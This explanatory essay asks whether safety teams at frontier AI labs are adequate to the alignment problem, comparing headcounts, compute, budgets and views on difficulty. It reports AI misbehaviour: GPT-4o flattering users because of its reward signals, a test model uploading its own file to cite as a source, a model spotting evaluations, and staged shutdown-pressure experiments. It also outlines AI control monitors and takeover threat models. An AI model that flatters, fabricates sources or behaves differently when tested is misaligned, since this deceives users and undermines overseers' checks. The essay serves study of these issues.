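# Are small safety teams at AI labs adequate to the size of the alignment problem?

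## Safety research programmes, the alignment problem and what adequacy means

Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when no one can check its work. The *alignment problem* is the unsolved task of doing this for systems at least as capable as people. Academics, non-profit institutes and government bodies work on it, but only a few companies, called *frontier labs*, train the most capable general AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each employs some people to make its models safe and far more to do everything else. Critics, outside researchers and the labs' own staff disagree about whether that is enough.

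### A model that did well on its tests

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in its chatbot ChatGPT. The developers first trained the model on a broad set of ideal responses, then used reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model answered prompts, reward signals scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The signals covered correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities. For this update the developers added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

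OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT‑4o update generally did well on offline evaluations, the tests a lab runs before release, and that a small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI weighed their concerns against the positive results and launched it. In general use, the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

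OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Clicks from users can favour agreeable answers. The training therefore produced the kind of answers it rewarded, but these were no longer the answers the developers wanted. The company had no release test for flattery and missed the difference.

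Großmann (2026) warns in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* against calling any product failure misalignment after the event, because almost any harm can pass for "unintended" unless someone has specified the intention beforehand. In this case OpenAI had already discouraged sycophancy, the field's word for this kind of flattery, in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. GPT-4o could give a frank answer, but its training had made a flattering one more likely. The failure therefore differed from a plain mistake, such as a wrong sum, which a more capable model would probably get right.

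Some definitions of alignment refer to an AI system's goals and values as well as its behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, notes that scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. Much research therefore uses the working definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

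The flattery was visible enough that OpenAI noticed it within days. The words "when no one can check its work" cover harder cases, such as a large body of code or a research plan from a system more skilled than its reviewers. Tests are also less useful if a model behaves differently when a situation looks like a test. The Singapore Consensus cites an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. The model mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of alignment.

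### What safety researchers do

A lab's *safety research programme* is the people, computing power and money it assigns to research on preventing serious harm from its models, including alignment research. Much of the daily work is experimental programming. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists typical projects. Researchers train a language model to subvert the lab's own safety techniques and measure how well it does. They run experiments on debate, a method in which models argue against one another to help a judge find the truth. They write scripts that generate thousands of test questions, or build tools to try out new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards.

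These projects draw on a few longer lines of research. In *scalable oversight*, researchers look for ways to keep a model honest and helpful once it surpasses the people who supervise it. In *AI control*, they look for ways to keep a system harmless in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. In *stress-testing*, they produce a misaligned model on purpose, much as a biologist breeds mice with a disease, and study how the failure arises. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that many of the alarming stories about AI models come from staged experiments. Researchers give a model a goal and some sensitive information, threaten it with shutdown or leave a gap in its supervision, and record what it does. The results show what can happen under pressure, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

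Anthropic's interpretability team traces the mechanisms inside a network that produce its answers, running quick experiments on toy networks and slower ones on large models. It has examined cases of planning and multi-step reasoning in Haiku 3.5, a commercial model.

Some safety research examines models already in use. At OpenAI, researchers have AI models read past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings permit it, and pick out those in which the user's mood worsened. The models then assess whether ChatGPT did anything misaligned that might explain the change, and group the findings by theme. OpenAI also investigates single incidents, following a procedure it published in September 2026 as *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes one from October 2025, during a test of whether a model could cite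 publicly available data. The model failed to find the information, uploaded a file of its own to a temporary hosting service and tried to cite that.

*Safety work in the broad sense* includes research, security, misuse prevention, content policy and product safeguards. The Singapore Consensus covers loss of control over AI systems as well as cyber attacks, biological weapons, sexual abuse imagery and harm to users' mental health. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, lists AI that acts against human goals as one risk among others.

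A safety problem is, roughly, an alignment problem if nobody intended the harm, as when GPT-4o flattered its users. Stealing a model or using it to write malware is deliberate, and labs need security and filters to prevent it. The tests OpenAI could use to block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, while its tests for hallucination and deception served more to track progress. After rolling back the GPT-4o update, the company committed to letting bad behaviour by the model block a launch too. A lab may therefore put a great deal into safety as a whole and still do little on alignment.

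Alignment research overlaps with work to prevent misuse. A defence against jailbreaks stops criminals from misusing a model and also makes the model behave as its developers intend. Anthropic's advertisement for its alignment team lists such defences among the team's topics, along with research on whether models have welfare of their own. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* treats malicious use and a model that deceives its operator as examples of the same kind of risk. A company's statement about its "safety" effort may therefore refer to very different kinds of work.

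### Progress, adequacy and proportion

Someone who asks whether a lab's safety team is good enough may be asking whether the team makes progress, whether that progress is enough, or whether the effort is proportionate.

A team makes progress if its work makes later models better aligned than they would otherwise have been, or makes people better able to tell whether models are aligned. The sycophancy tests that OpenAI added after April 2025 count as progress, and so does finding that a promising method fails. Progress in this sense does not measure how much work remains.

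A programme is *adequate* if it is enough to solve the alignment problem to a stated standard before a stated time. Because this depends on the outcome, an observer can only estimate the odds until then.

A programme is *proportionate* if its effort matches the size of the risk and the difficulty of the work, whether or not it succeeds. Risk and difficulty must be measured by what a careful person could have estimated when the lab set the budget. If they were measured by their true values, which may become known only years later, every failed programme would look too small in retrospect and every lucky one would look well judged. Courts deciding negligence cases likewise judge an act by what the person could have known at the time. Großmann applies this rule to the conduct of AI systems, and it fits a company's budget just as well.

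Two invented cases show how the last two properties come apart.

A safety programme can be proportionate and make real progress without being adequate. Suppose a lab expects to build a model more capable than its own scientists within five years. It puts as many researchers on alignment as on *capabilities research*, the work of making models able to do more. It gives the alignment staff priority access to computing power, brings in outside reviewers and closes down lines of work that fail. The team publishes good results every year. But all its methods for checking a model fail once the model is more skilled than the checkers, and fixing them requires theory that nobody will find for another twenty years, so the lab still has no solution when the five years are over.

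Suppose a lab with the same plans and the same estimates of the danger assigns a handful of people to alignment and lets them use whatever computing time the other teams leave over. In the second year, one of them tries a simple change to the training process, and it works in that model and every later one, including the one that outperforms the lab's scientists. The programme was adequate, but it was never proportionate, because nobody at the lab had grounds to expect the problem to be so easy.

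A small programme can also be proportionate. If the lucky lab had held strong evidence in advance that the simple change would work, it would have been sensible to assign only a handful of people. The same is true of a company whose models are too weak to do serious damage. Experts disagree about how difficult alignment is, so two careful observers who both understand a budget correctly can disagree about whether it is proportionate.

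### How safe, and by when

Whether safety research is "adequate" depends on the failure rate that someone is willing to tolerate. Suppose a lab reduces some failure to one conversation in a million. If 500 million people each hold one conversation a week, the failure still occurs about 500 times a week. The lab might accept that rate for flattery, but it probably should not accept the same rate for an AI agent that switches off its own monitoring.

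A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. Engineers of safety-critical systems already use safety cases, and frontier labs have begun to adopt them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises how the labs have done this and draws on established safety engineering for a better method. A safety case has to name a system and a use, which people leave out when they talk loosely about "solving alignment".

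In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Carlsmith defines failure as a loss of control in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, and become the dominant actors on the planet, with people sidelined or dead. Solving the problem means avoiding that outcome while building superintelligent agents, systems vastly better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task, and learning to draw safely on their main useful abilities. Carlsmith distinguishes this standard from several more demanding ones that "solve" could also mean.

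| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Solving the problem, in Carlsmith's sense | Safe access to the main benefits of superintelligent agents, with no loss of control up to that point |
| Near-term safety | No loss of control for, say, the first few decades after the first superintelligent systems |
| Permanent safety | Lasting security against loss of control |
| Safety at all scales | The ability to go on safely to the most powerful agents that anyone could ever build |
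| Fully competitive safety | The same ability, while keeping pace with even extremely incautious rivals |
| Complete alignment | Systems that fully share the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection |

A programme could meet the standard in the top row and miss all the others. Carlsmith also describes ways to avoid failure without solving the alignment problem. A company can decline to build superintelligent agents, or build them and use them only for a narrow set of tasks it knows are safe. Either choice reduces what its alignment researchers have to achieve.

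Großmann doubts that the general problem has a solution, because human values conflict and change, no method can certify a complex system for every situation it may meet, and systems that are each aligned can still do harm together. On that view, no programme of any size could meet a permanent standard of adequacy. The argument has less force against bounded standards, since Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead calls it unclear whether existing lines of research will suffice as systems grow more capable.

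The deadline matters as much as the standard. Carlsmith points out that a lab could solve the problem too late, because a rogue system is already at large or because less careful rivals hold most of the power. In practice the deadline is usually the moment when somebody trains or releases a model with certain abilities, rather than a calendar date. It therefore depends on the pace of capabilities research, much of which happens at the same labs as the safety research.

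OpenAI linked the adequacy of alignment work to the pace of scaling in September 2026. The Indian Express quotes Kai Chen, the company's new head of alignment research, as doubting that the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed". *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) quotes a longer version from the company, which continues "for much longer". The added words leave some time, whereas the shorter version implies that maximum speed is already too fast. In both versions, what counts as "enough" depends on the pace, so the same team with the same results might be adequate at one speed and inadequate at another. The large programme in the invented case, which needed twenty years and had five, could have become adequate without new researchers if the lab and every rival able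 to build the same model had waited.

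## How large the labs' safety programmes are

An *input measure* records what goes into a safety programme, such as its share of a lab's staff, computing power or money. People need input measures to judge whether a programme is proportionate, though these measures are not enough to establish that it is adequate. The labs publish very few of them, so most of what outsiders know comes from a staff count based on public web pages, executives' remarks, and announcements in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic moved people and computing power towards safety.

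### The Glass.ai count

Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (18 March 2026) estimates how many people work on safety at four leading labs. The labs declined to give her figures, so she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London.

Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on making AI systems safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic had 119 of them. The four labs had an estimated workforce of more than 11,000, so safety staff made up at most about 3.4 percent.

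Glass.ai found these people by crawling LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It looked for anyone whose work included aligning AI tools with human values, keeping them secure or preventing them from sending users into psychosis. The 373 therefore include everyone it found working on safety in this broad sense, and the number doing alignment research could be much smaller.

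The firm also counted broadly within each company, including people with titles as general as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Many bug hunters are outsiders, so some of the 373 may not be among the 11,000 employees.

Other features of the method lower the count, and Olson accepts that it probably missed relevant staff at every firm. A web crawler can't classify an engineer whose profile gives only a general title and whose name appears on no paper or team page. People who divide their time are even harder to count, since someone who spends two days a week removing dangerous material from training data might be counted as a whole person or not at all.

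OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again declined to supply better ones. xAI did not reply. OpenAI described its safety teams as large and growing, and Google DeepMind described an extensive team across the company. Anthropic, whose objection was the most specific, said that all its key teams did safety work, rather than a single department, and that the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing the risks of advanced AI as their day job.

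Anthropic's objection is plausible, since a crawler will be least accurate at a company that spreads safety work across many teams, but it includes no estimate of the error. If Glass.ai missed half of the relevant people, the true number was 746 and the share about 7 percent. For the share to reach a fifth, the four labs would have needed about 2,200 safety staff, and Glass.ai would have had to miss five out of every six. Missing half would be unsurprising in a count of this kind, but missing five-sixths would require most safety staff to be almost impossible to find online, or a much wider definition of safety work than the one Glass.ai used.

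In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese listed the organisations that work on AI safety, including the labs, and estimated the staff of each. His total was about 1,100 full-time equivalents, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as governance. His estimate for 2022 was about 400. Dividing Glass.ai's 373 by McAleese's total would not give the labs' share of the field, because the two counts define safety work differently.

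The field has probably grown since then. Short research fellowships could produce more than 2,000 graduates in 2026. But some of them will take other jobs, and many are beginners who need supervision from experienced researchers, who are scarce. A headcount doesn't distinguish new graduates from research group leaders.

### One lab, three percentages

Even with an exact count, people could disagree about how large a share of a lab works on safety. Suppose a lab has 4,000 employees, including 1,000 researchers, 120 of whom work on safety. Another 180 employees do other work that counts as safety in the broad sense, for a total of 300.

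A critic divides the 120 safety researchers by the 4,000 staff and gets 3 percent. The company's press office divides the 300 by the 4,000 and gets 7.5 percent. The head of research divides the 120 by the 1,000 researchers and gets 12 percent. All three did the arithmetic correctly, and the highest figure is four times the lowest.

The 12 percent figure is the right one for judging how the lab divides its research effort, because it leaves out staff such as salespeople and accountants, who do not make models more capable. The 7.5 percent figure is the share of the company's workforce that deals with harm of any kind. The 3 percent figure is useful mainly for following one lab over time, and even then it can mislead. If the lab hired 1,000 salespeople and left its research unchanged, the figure would fall to 2.4 percent.

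The research share also has a weakness, because labs differ in whom they call a researcher. Engineers who keep a training cluster running may contribute as much to the next model as the scientists who design it, and a lab that leaves those engineers out of its research headcount makes its safety share look larger.

The choice of denominator matters a great deal at real companies. The description of a December 2025 podcast interview, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), calls the part of OpenAI under its chief research officer, Mark Chen, "a 500-person lab". A safety team of 50 would be a tenth of that group and a far smaller part of the whole company. Glass.ai's figures allow a comparison only with all staff, so the 3.4 percent corresponds to the invented lab's 7.5 percent, not its 12 percent.

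### The staff Anthropic moved in 2026

Anthropic announced several transfers after Olson's column. In early September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security work. That move started in April, months before the public learned of the incidents that led Anthropic to pause some training.

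A larger announcement came on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) gives that date for the second of two essays on the pace of AI by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* (Mathur), the company had already transferred dozens of technical employees to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They came mainly from three teams that make models more capable or keep them running. The pre-training team handles the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. The reinforcement learning team then trains the model further, and the inference team runs finished models.

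Anthropic was also moving more than 100 other people, some of them senior technical leaders. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* describes them as technical employees. Their transfer was still under way when Amodei wrote, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

If the three groups do not overlap, they total well over 250 people, more than twice the 119 that Glass.ai had found at Anthropic in March. The 150 product engineers went to security, and the accounts of the November moves do not give the number of others who went to each of the four kinds of project, so the total does not show that the company's alignment research had tripled.

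Much of the work that Anthropic described in November was on security. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, was replacing outside software with its own, and had set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. Other work was directly related to alignment. Staff were improving the data and the reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. Before using major new algorithms in training, they were also assessing whether the algorithms would leave a model safe and possible to monitor.

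The transfers below, at an invented lab, show how much it matters where staff move. In the first, 100 product engineers move to security, and in the second, 100 capabilities researchers move to safety research.

| Share | Before | 100 product engineers move to security | 100 capabilities researchers move to safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers among all staff | 3% | 3% | 5.5% |
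| Safety work in the broad sense among all staff | 7.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Safety researchers among all researchers | 12% | 12% | 22% |

The lab could announce after either transfer that it had moved 100 people to safety, but the first would not change its alignment research. The second would nearly double its safety research and cut the number of researchers working on other things from 880 to 780. This would narrow the gap between the two groups more than hiring 100 new safety researchers, which would leave the other group at 880.

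Anthropic's November transfers drew partly on the reinforcement learning and pre-training teams, so they probably took some effort away from capabilities. That makes them a bigger shift in the balance between capabilities and safety than the earlier transfer of product engineers, even though fewer people may have moved. How much bigger depends on how long the transferred staff stay. Someone who joins a safety project only for the weeks of a training delay adds far less than someone who changes fields, and a newcomer to alignment research may need months to become useful.

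Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the decision. UA.News reports that smaller internal research continued, which will recover part of the lost time, and that the company intends to wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January. The postponement gives the transferred staff some time before the next model exists, but it does not stop capabilities research.

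### Computing power

Safety research needs computing power as well as staff. Training a deliberately misaligned model, or tracing the mechanisms inside a large one, uses the same scarce hardware that the lab uses to build and sell its products. At OpenAI, researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits" before a project can start, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to the company told the newspaper that researchers who did not work on language models had often been refused computing power or given too little to test their ideas. The article does not identify safety researchers among them, but it shows that headcount alone does not determine how much work a team can do.

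Two figures for OpenAI's computing power that circulated in 2026 measure different things. OpenAI reportedly moved 5 to 10 percent of computing power from training new models to safety. It also began using AI to monitor its most capable models, and this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored activity.

The first figure describes a transfer, so the total depends on how much computing power the lab already gave to safety. A lab that adds 5 percent of its computing power now gives 7 percent if it started from 2, and 20 percent if it started from 15. The amount also depends on what the percentage is a percentage of. If a lab has 100 units of computing power and uses 60 of them to train new models, a tenth of everything is 10 units, but a tenth of the training allocation is 6. As with staff, "safety" may include security and testing before release as well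 as alignment research.

The second figure came out of the August slowdown, when OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release to strengthen its monitoring, alignment and containment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the company promised not to pass the cost of the new monitoring on to customers.

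Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, an explainer from a Spanish technology site, describes how the system works. Detectors that need little computing power examine a model's internal activity one token (a short piece of text) at a time. When they find something suspicious, they pass the case to specialised AI agents, which can pass it on to more powerful ones. OpenAI made the system compulsory for reinforcement learning, and for evaluations with tool use, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also covers every use of Astra, the model whose computer security results had helped to prompt the slowdown.

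Xataka warns readers against taking the 20 percent for a share of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers. A short calculation shows how different those quantities are. Let *m* be the part of a lab's ordinary computing that it monitors. Monitoring then adds 0.2*m* to a total of 1, so its share of the new total is

0.2*m* / (1 + 0.2*m*).

If the lab monitors 5 percent of its computing, the monitor takes up about 1 percent of the total. If it monitors 30 percent, the monitor takes up 5.7 percent. A lab that monitored everything would use a sixth of its total computing power on the monitor. As Constantin notes, OpenAI did not disclose what share it monitors, so nobody outside the company can calculate its actual figure. According to Xataka, the overhead also varies a good deal with the kind of work.

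Monitoring is an operating cost that a lab pays every time a model runs. A lab that ran its models twice as much would spend twice as much on monitoring without learning anything new about alignment. Building a good monitor does take research, and the suspicious cases it catches may give researchers something to study, but researchers can't use the chips that run it for their experiments. The number is especially easy to misread at OpenAI, which in 2023 promised 20 percent of its computing power to safety research.

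Anthropic's restricted clusters are similarly hard to classify. They protect frontier models from theft, which is safety work in the broad sense, but the company also uses them to train and run those models. An accountant could reasonably count the whole cluster as a capabilities expense, or count the extra cost of the security measures as a safety expense. The two methods would produce very different totals.

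### Money

There is even less public information about safety budgets. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. He gives no number, and these efforts include informing the public and arguing for regulation as well as research.

Mark Chen made a comparable statement about OpenAI after current and former employees told the Irish Times that the company was neglecting long-term research in favour of ChatGPT. He said that "long-term, foundational research" still took the majority of OpenAI's computing power and investment. Chen linked this research to the company's plan for an automated researcher, an AI system that does research with little human help. The category includes work on making models more capable, so a lab could spend most of its money on this kind of research and almost nothing on alignment.

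An outsider also cannot work out what a safety programme costs from its headcount, because computing power is so expensive. Suppose the invented lab of 4,000 people has an annual budget of 12 billion dollars, with 2 billion for staff and 10 billion for computing. Its 120 safety researchers cost a million dollars each, or 120 million in total. If they use 2 percent of the computing, their programme costs 320 million dollars, which is 2.7 percent of the budget. If they use 10 percent, it costs 1.12 billion, or 9.3 percent.

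Some of what a lab gives up for safety would not appear in any budget. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Delaying a model is one such sacrifice. According to Mathur, Amodei regards a six-week delay as substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American companies. These losses are real, but they should not be counted as research spending, because a delay only gives researchers time, and how much they accomplish in it still depends on their number and equipment.

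Anthropic's stock market listing may not make its spending on safety research much clearer. The company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised 81.3 billion dollars, UA.News reports. American accounting rules require listed companies to disclose their total research and development spending, but not to report safety research separately.

### What outsiders would need to know

The labs could settle most of these questions without revealing how they train their models. An outsider would need the following from each of them, for the same date:

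- the number of employees and the number of researchers, with a statement of who counts as a researcher;
- the number of people in alignment research, in other safety research, and in security, policy and product safeguards, with part-time work converted into full-time equivalents and with contractors and fellows listed separately;
- the computing power that safety researchers actually used over the past year, as a share of the lab's total, with monitoring and other running costs kept apart;
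- the spending on safety research, including computing;
- for any transfer, the size of the programme beforehand, the teams that people left and joined, and whether the move is permanent.

A single report would not be enough, because safety staff also resign or return to their old teams. A lab that announces 100 arrivals but does not disclose 60 departures has gained only 40 people. Labs could show the net change by publishing figures every six months, using the same definitions each time.

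Someone would also have to check how a lab classifies its staff, since the lab has an interest in counting borderline work as safety. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell, so two honest managers might classify the people working on it differently. A separate category for such work would let readers include it in the safety total or leave it out.

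Anthropic's embedded evaluators might do the checking. Amodei says in his November essay that the company has begun working with these outside experts, who have access similar to an employee's. They could confirm most of the list above with the staff directory and the records of which teams used which chips, provided their terms allowed them to publish the result.

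## How large the alignment problem is

The number of people a safety programme needs depends on how much work alignment requires, and researchers disagree widely about that. Some think current methods are nearly good enough, while others think no lab could finish the work in time, however many people it hired.

### From nearly solved to unsolvable

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the difficulty of building safe advanced AI could range from very easy to impossible, and divides this range into three kinds of scenario.

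In the optimistic scenarios, techniques that existed in 2023 are already largely sufficient for alignment. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers supply the reward signal, and Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to judge answers against written principles. Safety failures are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe in these scenarios, and the main dangers are misuse, toxic output, widespread automation and shifts of power between countries. These dangers would still need a good deal of research, but a small alignment team would probably be enough.

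In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, and preventing it is feasible but requires a substantial scientific and engineering effort. Anthropic distinguishes "medium-easy" cases, in which researchers make steady progress by refining techniques like Constitutional AI, from "medium-hard" cases, in which the best hope is to understand the mechanisms inside the network. The size of a safety programme matters most in this middle range, and Anthropic says it aims its research there for a similar reason.

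In the pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control or choose the values of a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Safety researchers' job would then be to collect evidence that their techniques fail and to persuade the world's institutions to act on it. Anthropic adds a "near-pessimistic" case, in which the world might have to halt AI progress while it puts its collective effort into safety research.

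Anthropic assigned no probabilities to these scenarios. It warned that the most pessimistic ones might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Good behaviour in today's models is therefore weak evidence that the problem is small. Anthropic concluded that it should allow for the pessimistic scenarios until it can rule them out.

### Why pessimists expect today's methods to fail

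Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case for pessimism in a 2022 essay, "AGI Ruin". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Yudkowsky would accept a system that carries out some superhuman feat of engineering if the chance of it killing more than a billion people were below 50%. He thinks the problem can be solved in principle, and expects that people would work out which ideas succeed if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

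His argument starts with training, in which developers correct a model by letting it make mistakes and penalising them. They can't let a dangerous system try to kill its operators and then mark the attempt as wrong, so they have to train weaker systems in safe conditions and rely on the good behaviour carrying over to stronger ones.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why safety methods that work on weak AI systems may not carry over to stronger ones. Some problems do not arise in weak systems. For example, a model can't pretend to be aligned until it understands what its developers are looking for. If that kind of deception is about midway in the order in which the problems of superintelligence appear, about half of them will appear only after it does. A sharp gain in ability could also break many safeguards at once.

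He expects abilities to carry over to new situations better than goals do. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it does not correct a goal that matches the reward in every training example, even if that goal matches nothing the developers want elsewhere. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people later invented contraception.

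Engineers in other fields recover from surprises like these by studying the failure and trying again. Yudkowsky's most important claim is that alignment researchers will not have that chance, because a sufficiently powerful misaligned system would kill everyone the first time it failed. A cautious lab can't prevent this by building only weak systems, since he expects about five other groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first group that can.

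Little of this difficulty comes from a shortage of labour. Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from a century in the future, full of simple ideas that work, and guesses that its readers could build an aligned superintelligence in six months. In his view, the engineering is fairly quick, but finding out which ideas are right takes a century.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, restates the case for a general audience. It argues that a superintelligence built with today's machine learning methods would have strange, inhuman motives, and that people would not survive it.

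The essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* traces the disagreement to one belief, which its author holds, that general intelligence is all or nothing. On this view, a system without general intelligence only recombines abilities it already has. Once it gains general intelligence, its abilities soon grow sharply and its inner workings change. Experiments on a system whose general intelligence is weak would mislead researchers, because methods that ignored general intelligence would seem to work. The essay names Yudkowsky, Soares and John Wentworth as holding the pessimistic view, though it does not claim that they accept this explanation. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, and the staff of the major labs do not share the pessimistic view.

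### The strongest replies

Even if a lab gets only one chance with the first dangerous system, it can learn from weaker ones beforehand. Yudkowsky himself accepts that weaker systems can provide all sorts of information. A lab could run thousands of experiments on models slightly less capable than the first one able to overpower people, and be well prepared for that model. If abilities grow gradually, experiments on each model give some warning about the next, but if abilities jump, the experiments help less because they were done on a different kind of system.

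Progress so far counts against the strict all-or-nothing view. Models have overtaken people at some tasks while remaining poor at others, and they have become useful and dangerous without matching every human ability. This does not rule out a later jump, especially if AI systems begin to do most of the work of improving AI.

Other replies concern motives. Language models learn from a great deal of human writing, so they start with a good grasp of what people mean by an instruction, which earlier theorists had expected to be hard to supply. A system with strange motives could also still reliably refuse to deceive people or seize power in the situations it actually meets. If that is enough to prevent disaster, developers do not have to teach a machine all of human values, and their task is much smaller.

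Anthropic's more general reason for optimism about experiments is that there are so many possible systems, failures and remedies that people who reason without testing are likely to focus on problems that never arise and miss others that do. Pessimists can also cite this uncertainty. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which compares the company's models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Yudkowsky's response that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Pachocki expects new abilities at a perplexity level that he extrapolates from the trend, but according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), he does not know what they will be. Without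 knowing what its next model will be able to do, a lab can't list that model's safety problems in advance.

Even a moderately difficult alignment problem can be too large to solve in the time left. People who reject Yudkowsky's view of the difficulty may still think the danger is close. Zvi reports in *AI #194* that in November 2026 Christiano spoke of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months".

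### Serial and parallel work

How much a bigger team helps depends on the kind of work that remains. More people can speed up *parallel work*, which is research that many people can do at once, such as writing test questions or trying to jailbreak a hundred models. Hiring does not shorten *serial work*, in which each step must follow the one before. For example, researchers may have to train a model, discover an unexpected flaw and develop a theory of it before they know which experiment to run next.

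A simple formula, with invented numbers, illustrates the difference:

*T* = *S* + *P*/*N*

Here *T* is the number of years needed to solve the problem, *S* is the years of serial work, *P* is the researcher-years of parallel work, and *N* is the number of researchers. Suppose *S* is 3 and *P* is 600.

| Researchers | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9 |
| 200 | 6 |
| 400 | 4.5 |
| 600 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 |
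| 10,000 | 3.06 |

Increasing the number of researchers from 100 to 200 saves three years, but increasing it from 900 to 1,000 saves only about 24 days. The total time never falls below three years, however many researchers there are.

The number of people needed to meet a deadline is the parallel work divided by the time left after the serial work, or *N* = *P*/(*T* − *S*). With three years of serial work and 600 researcher-years of parallel work, a four-year deadline requires 600 people, and a deadline of three and a half years requires 1,200. A deadline of two and a half years can't be met, because the serial work alone takes longer.

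Anthropic's scenarios correspond roughly to different values of *S* and *P*. The values below are also invented.

| Scenario | Serial years | Parallel researcher-years | Time with 100 people | Time with 400 | Time with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.5 | 100 | 1.5 years | 0.75 years | 0.6 years |
| Intermediate | 3 | 600 | 9 years | 4.5 years | 3.6 years |
| Near-pessimistic | 15 | 3,000 | 45 years | 22.5 years | 18 years |

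If four years remain, a team of 100 is adequate in the optimistic case, but no team is adequate in the near-pessimistic case. Hiring decides the outcome only in the intermediate case. The fully pessimistic case cannot be given values because the work never ends.

### Why the ratio to capabilities staff matters

The number of people doing capabilities research does not appear in the formula. It matters because their work sets the deadline.

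Suppose, again with invented numbers, that building the dangerous model takes 16,000 researcher-years, all of which can be done in parallel. A lab with 4,000 capabilities researchers will finish in four years. Its 400 safety researchers need four and a half years to solve the intermediate problem, so they will finish half a year after the model is built.

Whether the safety work finishes first depends on the size of the lab as well as the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers. If the lab is ten times smaller and keeps the same ratio of one to ten, its 40 safety researchers need 18 years and its 400 capabilities researchers need 40, so the safety work is finished 22 years earlier. If the lab is instead ten times larger, with the same ratio, its 4,000 safety researchers need a little over three years, but its 40,000 capabilities researchers finish in about five months.

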